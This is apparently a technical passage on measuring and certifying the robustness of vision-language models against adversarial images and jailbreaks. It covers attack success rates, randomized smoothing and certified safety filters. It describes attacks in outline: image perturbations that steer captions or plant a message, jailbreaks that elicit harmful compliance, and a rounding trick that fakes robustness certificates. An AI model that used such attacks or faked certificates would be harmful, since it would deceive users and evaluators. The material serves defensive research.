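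The measure that matters depends on the harm. An attacker who needs the model to produce one particular sentence gains nothing from a different wrong answer, but any wrong answer is a failure for a user who relies on the model to read a chart.

### The uncertainty from a small set of images

Many of these rates come from 100 images, and another 100 would have given somewhat different numbers. A confidence interval shows how different. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the underlying success rates that are compatible with the observed count. It leaves out a rate if a count at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. With 0 successes in 100 images, the upper end is the rate p for which

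(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

which gives p = 3.6%.

| Successes in 100 images | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 6 | 2.2% to 12.6% |

For LLaVA, Xia and colleagues report success rates of 0% for FARE on visual questions, and 3% under M-Attack and 6% under FOA-Attack on captions with an encoder they had smoothed. The confidence intervals for 3% and 6% overlap widely, so these results alone don't show that FOA-Attack is stronger against that encoder. Intervals are wider for rates near 50%. For example, 50 successes in 100 give an interval of 40% to 60%.

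The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. It is valid only if they are a random sample of the images that matter, so a result on photographs may not hold for screenshots or scanned documents. It also applies only to the attack that was tested. Schlarmann and Hein's 10-step attack had no successes on 100 photographs, which gives an interval of 0% to 3.6%, but running 5,000 steps raised the rate to 83%. The interval is correct for the 10-step attack on similar photographs, but it doesn't limit how often a stronger attack could succeed, even if testing 1,000 images without a success narrowed it to between 0% and 0.4%.

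### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which cases the attacker cares about, what the attacker can do and how many tries each case gets. They argue that two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). Their examples are jailbreaks of text models, but the argument also applies to images.

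One of the comparisons that Chouldechova's team examined fails on coherence. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their jailbreak on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older one called GCG. Their method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of success per answer, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova's team then sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers highly random, and recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests.

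Validity can fail if the judge makes different mistakes on different models. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge accepts and FPR the share of failures it wrongly accepts, the expected ASR is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two models have the same true rate of 50%. On model A's answers the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and on model B's it has 0.90 and 0.30. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the expected ASR is 46% for A and 60% for B. If researchers know the error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate, α. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately for each model and each attack. They report that judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

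Two published VLM results show how to apply the two conditions. Li and colleagues report an ASR of 95% for M-Attack on GPT-4o, and Yuan and colleagues report 23.4% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4. Both used a budget of 16/255, 300 steps and the same three surrogate encoders, but these results don't establish that GPT-5.4 is four times as robust, because the test sets and cut-offs differed. Li's team used 100 images and a cut-off of 0.3, which counts answers loosely related to the target as successes. Yuan's team used 1,000 image pairs and a cut-off of 0.5, which requires an answer to describe roughly the same subject as the target.

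Li's larger test allows a fairer comparison. Moving from 100 to 1,000 images lowers the rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 86.8%, and raising the cut-off to 0.5 lowers it further to 61.4%. The gap between the two models shrinks from about 72 points to 38, so nearly half of it came from the test images and the cut-off. Sampling error can't explain the remaining 38 points, because with 1,000 images each rate is uncertain by only about three points either way.

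Yuan's team also ran M-Attack with momentum, which Li's main test did not use. This probably matters little, since adding momentum lowered the ASR on GPT-4o only from 95% to 93% in Li's test. Yuan's team took its target images from a different collection, which may be easier or harder to imitate. The comparison also assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models' captions.

If these differences are small, M-Attack works less well on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, though the same may not be true of other attacks.

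## How randomized smoothing produces a certified radius

Randomized smoothing replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof about a new model, built from the original one. The original, or base model f, gives any image one label from a fixed list, so models that answer in free text need extra steps. The smoothed model g gives an image x the label that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, is added to every pixel value:

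g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

If f calls 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "horse" and 10% "dog", g calls the photograph "horse".

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing g's label. If f chooses the top label with probability at least p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, g keeps its label under every change with an ℓ2 norm below

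R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a position on it, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) about 2. If there are only two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of the top label. For the horse photograph with σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The short formula is also valid for longer lists of labels, because no rival can have a probability above 1 − p, but it can give a much smaller radius. If the top label has a probability of 60% and no other label exceeds 10%, the full formula gives 0.38 and the short one 0.13. Evaluators mostly accept this loss because the short formula requires them to estimate only one probability.

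### Why a small shift cannot change the vote much

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud around it, and moving the image moves the whole cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap, so a noisy image that is likely in one is almost as likely in the other. The base model's output depends only on the noisy image it receives, so the vote shares can change only a little.

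The worst case for the defender is a base model that gives the wrong label to exactly those noisy images that lie furthest out in the direction of the move. A flat boundary at right angles to the move then separates the two labels. Only the position along that one direction matters, so the calculation is the same for four pixels as for 338,688 numbers. A move of length r lowers the top label's share from p to, at worst,

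Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the lowest possible shares are:

| Length of the move (ℓ2) | Lowest possible share of "horse" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

The majority disappears at 0.64, the radius given by the formula. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size. No larger radius can be proved from p and σ alone, because a base model with the flat boundary would lose its majority at this one. Real networks usually keep their majority beyond it. When Cohen's team attacked a smoothed model, they found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for only 17% of the images.

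The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a 224 × 224 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radii are below 2.

### From votes to a radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure for one image has four steps.

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of the image (they used 100) and pick the most frequent label.
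2. Run f on a new and much larger batch of n noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count how many get that label.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound for p, a value that exceeds the true p with probability at most α. The usual choice for α is 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must contain new samples because the label was chosen for being the most common in the first batch. It came out on top partly by luck, so its share of that batch tends to overestimate its true probability under noise.

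The bound in the third step is the lower end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact interval described earlier for attack success rates. It is the value of p at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is α. With σ = 0.5 and 900 of 1,000 votes for "horse", the bound is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56. With 9,000 of 10,000 votes, the radius is 0.61. If the vote share stays at 90%, more copies bring the radius closer to 0.64, the value for a true p of 0.9.

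If all n copies get the same label, the bound is α^(1/n), the solution of pⁿ = α. This limits the radius that n copies can certify, however robust the model is.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound for p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | none (abstain) |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

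No perturbation can change the output of a model that gives every image the same label, yet 10,000 noisy copies of an image certify a radius of at most 1.60. Certifying a radius of 2.0 at the same noise level would take about 218,000 copies. For a fixed number of copies, the maximum certifiable radius is proportional to the noise level σ.

Cohen's team needed 110 seconds per image with 100,000 copies. Later work often uses fewer copies. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating radii with less computation, compares its method with standard smoothing at 500 to 10,000 copies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. Two certified radii are therefore hard to compare without knowing n and α.

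Zargarbashi's team also tried to reduce the computation by weakening the guarantee. They replaced the certificate with a test calibrated so that, on average over many inputs, it wrongly approves at most 5% of them, where a wrong approval means that an attacker has changed the label. The test therefore doesn't prove that any single approved image is robust. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it needed 51 model runs per image instead of 2,000. It approved 56% of the images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing.

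### Using a certificate on an image that may be altered

The user of a deployed model can run the procedure on a received image without knowing whether someone has altered it. If the procedure returns a radius of 0.6 and an attacker moved the original image by at most 0.6, the original lies within the certified distance of the received image, so g gives both the same label. If the procedure abstains or returns a smaller radius, the user can reject the answer, although the image may still be robust.

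An attacker can make the model abstain most of the time, without making it predict a wrong label, by pushing an image to a point where the top label has barely more than half of the votes. Abstention is less of a problem on unaltered ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues' quicker procedure, which only predicts g's label, abstained on 12% of images at σ = 0.25 when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

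The attacker also must not know the noise in advance, or they could fit the change to those particular noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who knows everything about the model but not the noise, which the defender redraws for every query.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a test set has five images. The model labels three correctly, with radii of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, labels one incorrectly with a radius of 1.2, and abstains on the last. The mislabeled image and the abstention don't count toward certified accuracy at any radius, so it is 60% at radius 0, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.8.

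In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker limited to that radius could, for example, change 1,000 pixel values by about 4 steps each on the 0 to 255 scale. Their base model was a standard network trained on noisy images.

The next big improvement came from removing the noise before classification. The proof allows any base model, so it can be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, as the denoiser. It reached 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 using only pretrained models. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) runs the denoiser several times on each noisy copy with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. It reported 77.8%, which appears to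 be the highest published figure for this radius.

Much of this depends on the classifier used with the denoiser. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) re-runs both methods with a smaller classifier and introduces a new method that trains a single network to handle the noise directly. All results are for 500 images.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time per image |
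|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 1 min 20 s |
| Carlini and colleagues, re-run | 76.2% | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| Xiao and colleagues, re-run | 77.8% | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% | 52 min 20 s |
| Single network | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

At radius 0.5 the last two methods differ by three images out of 500, but the single network is about 30 times as fast and far better at larger radii. The comparison is not quite even, since the two re-runs used 10,000 noisy copies and the other rows used 100,000.

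More noise raises the possible radius but makes images harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested Carlini's method on ImageNet with 10,000 copies.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

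The 0% follows from the cap of 1.60, so any model with this σ, n and α would score 0%. Sun's team tried to avoid the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. The proof then requires σ to be constant around the image, so a second smoothed model chooses σ and certifies that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Their best version reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. It certified some images at every radius in the table, but one of the two fixed noise levels did better at each radius.

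### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many papers condense these results into one number, the average certified radius, in which wrongly labelled images count as 0. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using it. They found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those claims were based only on the average radius.

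A simple counterexample uses a test set with two equally common classes and noise with σ = 1. One model always predicts the same class, so it is right on half of the images and noise never changes its prediction. The other model correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant answer | Average radius, 90% right on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
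| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the useless model, which gives a constant answer, always ranks higher because its radii keep growing while the other model's can't exceed 1.28. With 100,000 copies, certified accuracy at radius 1 is 50% for the useless model and 100% for the other, so a table of certified accuracy would show the problem.

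The average certified radius favours easy images because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. The training methods that Sun and colleagues examined achieved a higher average radius than plain training on noisy images, but all of them did worse on hard images. They then dropped hard images from the training data, gave easy ones more weight, and set a new record for the average radius on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. They recommend reporting how p is distributed over the test images instead of the average radius.

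### What the proof covers

*Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, notes that the certificate covers the smoothed classifier g. Anyone who certifies g but deploys the base classifier f to save computing time therefore has no guarantee.

The certificate also covers only whether a prediction is stable, not whether it is correct. A smoothed model that labels a horse a giraffe on 99% of noisy copies gets a large radius for "giraffe". Certified accuracy accounts for this by comparing the predicted label with the correct one, but a user with a new image doesn't have the correct label.

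The sampling adds a small chance of error. With α = 0.001, certifying 1,000 images produces at most one false certificate on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on certificates without random sampling, argues that even this rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering it takes many more copies. But if all the votes agree, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many copies for the same radius. The error can't reach zero, though, and running the model thousands of times per image already takes a lot of compute.

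### When rounding breaks the proof

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) built a base model that exploits this difference. It takes a single pixel value x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return 1.

On a computer, the small rounding errors in x depend on the value to which the noise was added. The result passes the test almost every time when the noise is added to 210/255, but only about 46% of the time when it is added to 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies the answer 1 at 210/255 with a radius of 1.26, but the smoothed model answers 0 at the value 0, only about 0.82 away. Voráček and Hein used a simpler and looser bound than Clopper–Pearson. The Clopper–Pearson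 bound would have certified an even larger false radius of 1.9.

Rounding breaks the proof, which relies on the clouds of noisy copies around two images overlapping, because it leaves traces in the last digits that reveal the original image. Voráček and Hein considered two CIFAR-10-sized images that differ by at most 2/255 in any pixel value. For many such pairs, a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other with probability at most about 2 in 10 million, although the two clouds would overlap in exact arithmetic. They also constructed a classifier that gets certificates with a radius of 3 on all 1,000 of their test images, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could fake its certificates this way if it knew the test images in advance.

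Their repaired version of the sampling procedure stays valid under rounding. It needs only a source of fair coin flips and runs at essentially the same speed for images, whose pixel values come in fixed steps. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates were very similar to the old ones, so published figures such as the 49% are probably not far off. They note that finding no counterexample among a few classifiers doesn't prove the old procedure safe, and recommend always using the repaired one for images.

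## Certificates for models that answer in text

Randomized smoothing needs one label to win most of the votes, but a VLM answers each noisy copy of the input with a sentence. If each distinct sentence counts as its own label, a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives more than 10⁸⁹ possible labels for 20-token answers.

The proof still holds when the list of labels is long, but the votes are split among more of them. Ten noisy copies of a photograph of horses may produce ten captions with the same meaning but different wording. Each caption then has a tenth of the votes, and the procedure abstains because none has a majority. The full formula doesn't require a majority because it compares the top label with the runner-up. If the most common caption has 5% of the votes and no other has more than 1%, the certified radius is 0.17 at σ = 0.5. This guarantee is nearly useless, though, because it covers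 only one exact wording, which the model produces for just 5% of the noisy copies.

Researchers have therefore certified something narrower than the sentence: a choice from a list of descriptions, the class the sentence belongs to, the image features the language model uses to write it, or a safety filter's verdict.

### Choosing from a list of descriptions

A CLIP-style model already picks from a fixed list, so ordinary smoothing works without changes, but it is slow. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) measured 67 seconds per ImageNet image for one version of CLIP with 100,000 noisy copies. The user can also reword the class descriptions, such as "a picture of a ship", at any time, and each new wording makes a new classifier that needs its own certificates.

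Their first method, incremental smoothing, reuses the certificate of an earlier wording. Suppose the old classifier answers "ship" on at least a share p of the noisy copies, and the two classifiers disagree on at most a share ζ of them. The new classifier must then answer "ship" on at least p − ζ, so its radius is at least

σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ)

With σ = 0.25, p = 0.90 and ζ = 0.01, the radius shrinks only from 0.32 to 0.31. The method saves time because it takes few samples to estimate a share close to zero accurately. If the classifiers agree on all of 10,000 copies, ζ is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence. The new classifier therefore has to process 10,000 copies instead of 100,000.

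The idea comes from work on compressed networks, where the old and new versions rarely disagree on more than 1% of the copies, but prompts with different wordings disagree more. Nirala's team took the 80 prompt templates that OpenAI published for ImageNet and treated 70 as already certified and 10 as new. Even templates with almost identical text features could give the same image very different vote shares, so the team searched for the certified template that agreed best with the new one on each image. At σ = 0.25, about 30% of 500 images had a certified template that disagreed with the new one on less than 1% of the copies. The other images needed the full procedure.

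The algorithm uses the same 10,000 copies to pick the best of the 70 known templates and to bound ζ. The chosen template may have agreed with those copies partly by luck, so the probability of a false bound could be up to 70 times the stated one. Cohen's procedure avoids this problem by drawing a second batch of copies after choosing a label. Dividing the allowed error by 70 would also fix it, and the bound on ζ in the example above would rise only from 0.07% to 0.11%.

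A simpler and far more effective method is to store the image features of all the noisy copies once and compare them with each new description, since a new description changes only the text features. This gives exactly the same radii as ordinary smoothing. To reduce storage, the team also tried replacing the stored features with a multidimensional bell curve fitted to them. The speed-ups below apply only to new descriptions, because the first certificate for an image takes as much computation as before.

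| Method (same CLIP version, ImageNet) | Speed-up | Storage | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental smoothing | 0.94 to 1.68 times | 40 MB per known prompt | yes, with the corrected error |
| Stored features | 46 times | 205 MB per image | yes |
| Fitted bell curve | 137 times | 8 MB per image | no |

Incremental smoothing helps least at high noise, where the templates disagree most, and at σ = 1.0 it was slower than starting from scratch. Its largest speedup for any model and dataset was 3.27 times. The fitted curve sometimes gave a radius above the certified one. Lowering the estimated vote share by 1% kept the radius below the certified one in almost all tests, but this isn't guaranteed for other images.

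All three methods make certification faster without making CLIP more robust. Nirala's team also measured the radii after CLIP's preprocessing, which enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224. If this simply turned every pixel into a 7 × 7 block, it would multiply the ℓ2 norm of any change by seven, so a radius of 0.7 after the enlargement would cover only 0.1 before it. The team found that certificates for CLIP in the original image space are very limited.

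### Sorting answers into classes

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, let the VLM answer freely and pass each answer to an oracle, a second language model that assigns it to a class. The VLM and the oracle together form a classifier, so smoothing applies to the pair. For content moderation, the oracle marks answers as harmful or harmless. For a robot, it maps the text to one of a fixed set of commands, such as closing the gripper. For answers of any other kind, it groups them by meaning, in four steps:

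1. Add noise to the image n times, keep the question fixed, and collect n answers.
2. Start a list with the first answer and give it one vote.
3. Compare each further answer with those on the list. If the oracle finds one with the same meaning, that one gets the vote. Otherwise the new answer joins the list with one vote.
4. Return the answer with the most votes, and compute the radius from its count.

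The horse captions now form one group and can win a majority. But the theorem requires a classifier fixed before the voting starts, and here the groups depend on which answers come first. For example, the oracle might equate "brown horses in a field" with "horses in a field" and "horses in a field" with "animals in a field", but not the first phrase with the last. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing a reference answer from a small first batch, then drawing a fresh batch and asking the oracle only whether each new answer means the same as the reference. Seferis and colleagues prove their results for two classes and call the extension to more classes straightforward, but their experiments use only the harmful and harmless classes.

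The certificate covers the majority verdict. If the oracle marks 60% of the answers to noisy copies as harmless, the image can get a certificate for "harmless", but a user who sees the answer to just one noisy copy still has a 40% chance of reading a harmful one. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothed system doesn't return the same kind of output as the VLM.

The same construction would also work for a targeted attack, although they didn't test this. The oracle would check whether an answer tells the user to reset their password. If none of 10,000 noisy answers does, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.60, and no image within that radius can make most of the noisy answers contain the attacker's message. A developer who shows users a single noisy answer would want a stricter guarantee, for example that the message appears in less than 1% of noisy answers. The radius for that guarantee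 is σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.99)), or about 0.44.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues assume that the oracle has an error rate ε and errs equally often in both directions. The correction described earlier for a judge's mistakes then turns q, the share of answers marked as harmless, into p, the true share:

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

The evaluator computes a lower bound for q from the votes and converts it into one for p. With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944, and the radius at σ = 0.5 grows from 0.64 to 0.80. Symmetric errors make a majority look smaller than it is, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that an evaluator who knows only that ε is below 0.5 can safely ignore the errors and use q in place of p.

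The correction formula needs the oracle's exact error rate, ε. The corrected p rises with ε, so using an upper limit for ε may give a p that is too high. If the evaluator enters 0.05 but the oracle makes no mistakes, the computed radius is 0.80, about a quarter larger than the true radius of 0.64.

The advice to ignore an unknown error fails if the errors are not symmetric, as they often aren't for judges of harmful text. Let a be the share of harmful answers that the oracle passes as harmless, and b the share of harmless answers that it rejects. Then

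p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b)

An oracle with an error rate below one half can still lead to a false certificate. In a constructed example, which Seferis and colleagues don't consider, the oracle passes 20% of harmful answers and never rejects a harmless one. If it marks 55% of the noisy answers as harmless, the true share of harmless answers is 0.35/0.8, or 44%. With 10,000 copies, the lower bound for q would be about 0.53, so the procedure would certify "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful.

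The same equation shows that an evaluator can ignore the errors when q is at least a/(a + b). This threshold is one half for equal error rates, as in the theorem, and 0.8 if the oracle passes harmful answers four times as often as it rejects harmless ones. An evaluator with a reliable upper bound on a can instead use (q − a)/(1 − a) as a lower bound on p, whatever b is. The table gives the resulting radii at σ = 0.5.

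| Lower bound for q | Radius, errors ignored | Radius if a is at most 0.05 | Radius if a is at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.03 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

The correction hardly matters when almost all answers pass, but when only about half pass, it determines whether there is a certificate. Finding a reliable limit for *a* is harder, because it has to hold for the answers to one particular image and question. An oracle with a low average error rate might still miss most harmful answers on one topic. The oracle in the experiments received only the VLM's answer, not the question, so it might pass a short "Yes, that would work" in reply to a dangerous question.

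### The experiment with LLaVA 1.6

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6 with 40 harmful requests, such as one for step-by-step instructions for robbing a bank. Qi and colleagues had collected these requests in 2024 to show that an altered image can make a VLM comply with them. For each request, Seferis and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 copies of the accompanying image with added noise (σ = 0.5) and used Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, as the oracle. They assume that a strong language model is a nearly perfect judge and don't report a measured error rate for Gemma 2.

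The main result concerns cost. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and about half of the radius with 10,000. This agrees with their approximate formula, in which n copies yield a fraction

1 − 1.64 · z/√n

of the radius that unlimited copies would give, where z is 3.29 for an error probability of 0.001. The fraction is 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. The formula assumes that most inputs have a vote share above 0.7, and it breaks down for small samples. It predicts a radius of zero at 29 copies, where a unanimous vote would already certify 0.40. On four graphics processors, certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. Up to about 50 copies it took no longer than a single answer, because the copies run in parallel.

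One of the four requests with individually reported results could not get a certificate for "harmless" because LLaVA complied with it on most noisy copies, even without an attack. Smoothing preserves the model's majority behaviour, so it can't produce a refusal when the model complies on most copies.

All 40 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get the largest possible radius on every one. The experiment doesn't show whether LLaVA still gives useful answers to ordinary questions about images with this much noise. It also didn't include attacks on the smoothed system, so its only results are certificates.

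### Certifying the image features

Xia and colleagues certify the features that the vision encoder passes to the language model. Their method, Feature-Space Smoothing, scales the features of each noisy copy of the image to length 1 and averages them. The encoder has to run many times, but the language model writes only one answer, from the averaged features.

A score S between 0 and 1 takes the place of the vote share:

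S = ½ · (1 + the average cosine similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean image)

S is 1 if noise doesn't affect the features. Like a vote share, S is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so the same worst-case argument limits how fast it can fall as the image moves. For any change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the cosine similarity between the smoothed features of the altered image and the original features of the clean image is at least

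2 · Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

as long as this number is positive. With σ = 0.25 and S = 0.9, the bound is 0.62 for a change of 0.1 and 0.07 for a change of 0.3. Xia and colleagues count the features as protected while the similarity is at least 0.5, which gives the certified radius

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(S) − Φ⁻¹(0.75))

or 0.15 in this example. An encoder with S below 0.75 gets no radius at all. To raise S without retraining the encoder, the team adds a small denoising network before it and a correction network after it.

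They compute their own radii directly from an estimate of S over 10,000 noisy copies, but use a lower confidence bound for the ordinary smoothing they compare against. A standard safety margin for 10,000 samples would lower S in the example from 0.90 to about 0.88 and the radius from 0.15 to 0.13, so omitting it makes the comparison slightly too favourable to their method.

The bound extends to a decision if the decision only compares the features with a fixed list of texts, as in a CLIP-style model. If the winning text has a cosine similarity of a₁ with the clean image and a rival has a₂, and the two texts have a similarity of ρ with each other, the winner stays ahead of that rival as long as the similarity between the clean and the altered features exceeds

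γ = √(1 − (a₁ − a₂)²/(2(1 − ρ)))

The same formula then gives the radius, with (1 + γ)/2 in place of 0.75, using the largest γ over all competing texts. For well-separated texts with a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, γ is 0.89. For two similar captions with a₁ = 0.30, a₂ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, γ is 0.997, so almost any shift in the features could change the chosen caption.

There is no such formula for generated text. The language model may react to small differences in its input, and the bound on the features doesn't limit how much its output changes. A guaranteed similarity of 0.5 also allows an angle of 60 degrees between the clean and the altered features. If the features of the attacker's target image are at right angles to those of the clean image, the altered features could have a similarity of 0.87 with the target and only 0.5 with the original, and still satisfy the certificate. Only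 a guaranteed similarity above 0.71 would ensure that they stay closer to the original than to such a target.

Certifying the generated text would require a proof that the language model writes the same answer for all features within the certified angle, and no verifier can do this for a network of that size. Xia and colleagues call certification of the whole model expensive and challenging, and they test the generated text with attacks instead. Their certified radii also apply to a single summary feature of the image, but LLaVA's language model reads the features of separate patches. In their LLaVA tests, they average only eight noisy copies, whereas the theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise.

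### Changing the image and the text together

The methods above keep the text fixed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who changes the image within an ℓ2 budget and also appends up to d tokens to the text. It certifies LLaVA-Guard, a VLM that reads an image, a text and a written policy and returns "Safe" or "Unsafe". The attacker wants to turn "Unsafe" into "Safe". Since there are only two possible verdicts, the votes aren't split among many different answers. The certificate covers only this verdict, not what another VLM would write about the same image.

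An evaluator can't simply combine separate certificates for the image and the text, because each assumes that the other input stays the same. An image change and a text change may each remove most of the majority's margin, so together they can overturn the verdict even when each is within its own limit.

Delattre and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and replace each token in the appended part of the text with a random one with probability β, usually 0.25. Their theorem gives the worst case for both kinds of noise together. An attack makes some noisy image–text pairs more likely than before and others less likely. The worst filter for the defender answers "Unsafe" only on the pairs whose probability falls the most, up to the observed share of "Unsafe" verdicts. The total probability of these pairs after the attack is the lowest share of "Unsafe" verdicts that the attacker can cause.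 For each pair, the change in probability is the product of an image factor and a text factor, so a single cut-off for the product determines the worst case. With noise on the text alone, many pairs have the same factor, which makes the cut-off awkward to set. The Gaussian noise on the image removes these ties and leaves one equation with one solution, which a computer finds in less than a second. If the attacker changes only the image, the result matches Cohen's theorem.

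Text noise gives weak guarantees. If it masks each appended token with probability 0.25, it hides all three tokens of a three-token attack in only 1.6% of the noisy texts, and the guaranteed share of "Unsafe" verdicts can't exceed that. Random replacement does somewhat better, but requiring a majority of "Unsafe" verdicts would still be too strict. Delattre and colleagues therefore flag an input as unsafe if the share of "Unsafe" verdicts is above 0.0046%. This low threshold makes it very hard for an attacker to get an unsafe input through, but it also makes false alarms more likely. A filter that wrongly labels one in 1,000 noisy versions of a harmless picture "Unsafe" would flag that picture. The team reports that smoothing lowers the filter's accuracy, mainly by corrupting the text, and that the loss is smaller if the noise affects only the appended tokens.

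The evaluation used 400 examples based on a collection of hateful memes. LLaVA-Guard classifies each example's text and image as safe separately but their combination as unsafe. The averages below cover only the 100 examples for which at least one of the text-protecting methods produced a certificate. The joint method's image radius accounts for one appended token.

| Method | Average image radius | Average number of appended tokens |
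|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee is only slightly weaker than the separate ones. The image radii are much larger than those of ordinary classifiers, mostly because the low threshold adds 3.91σ to every image-only radius. An average of 3.99 is impossible at σ = 0.5, where 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.61, so these results must come from the team's other noise level, σ = 1.0. At that level, an image gets a radius of 3.91 even if only half of its noisy copies receive the verdict "Unsafe", whereas under a majority rule it would get no radius.

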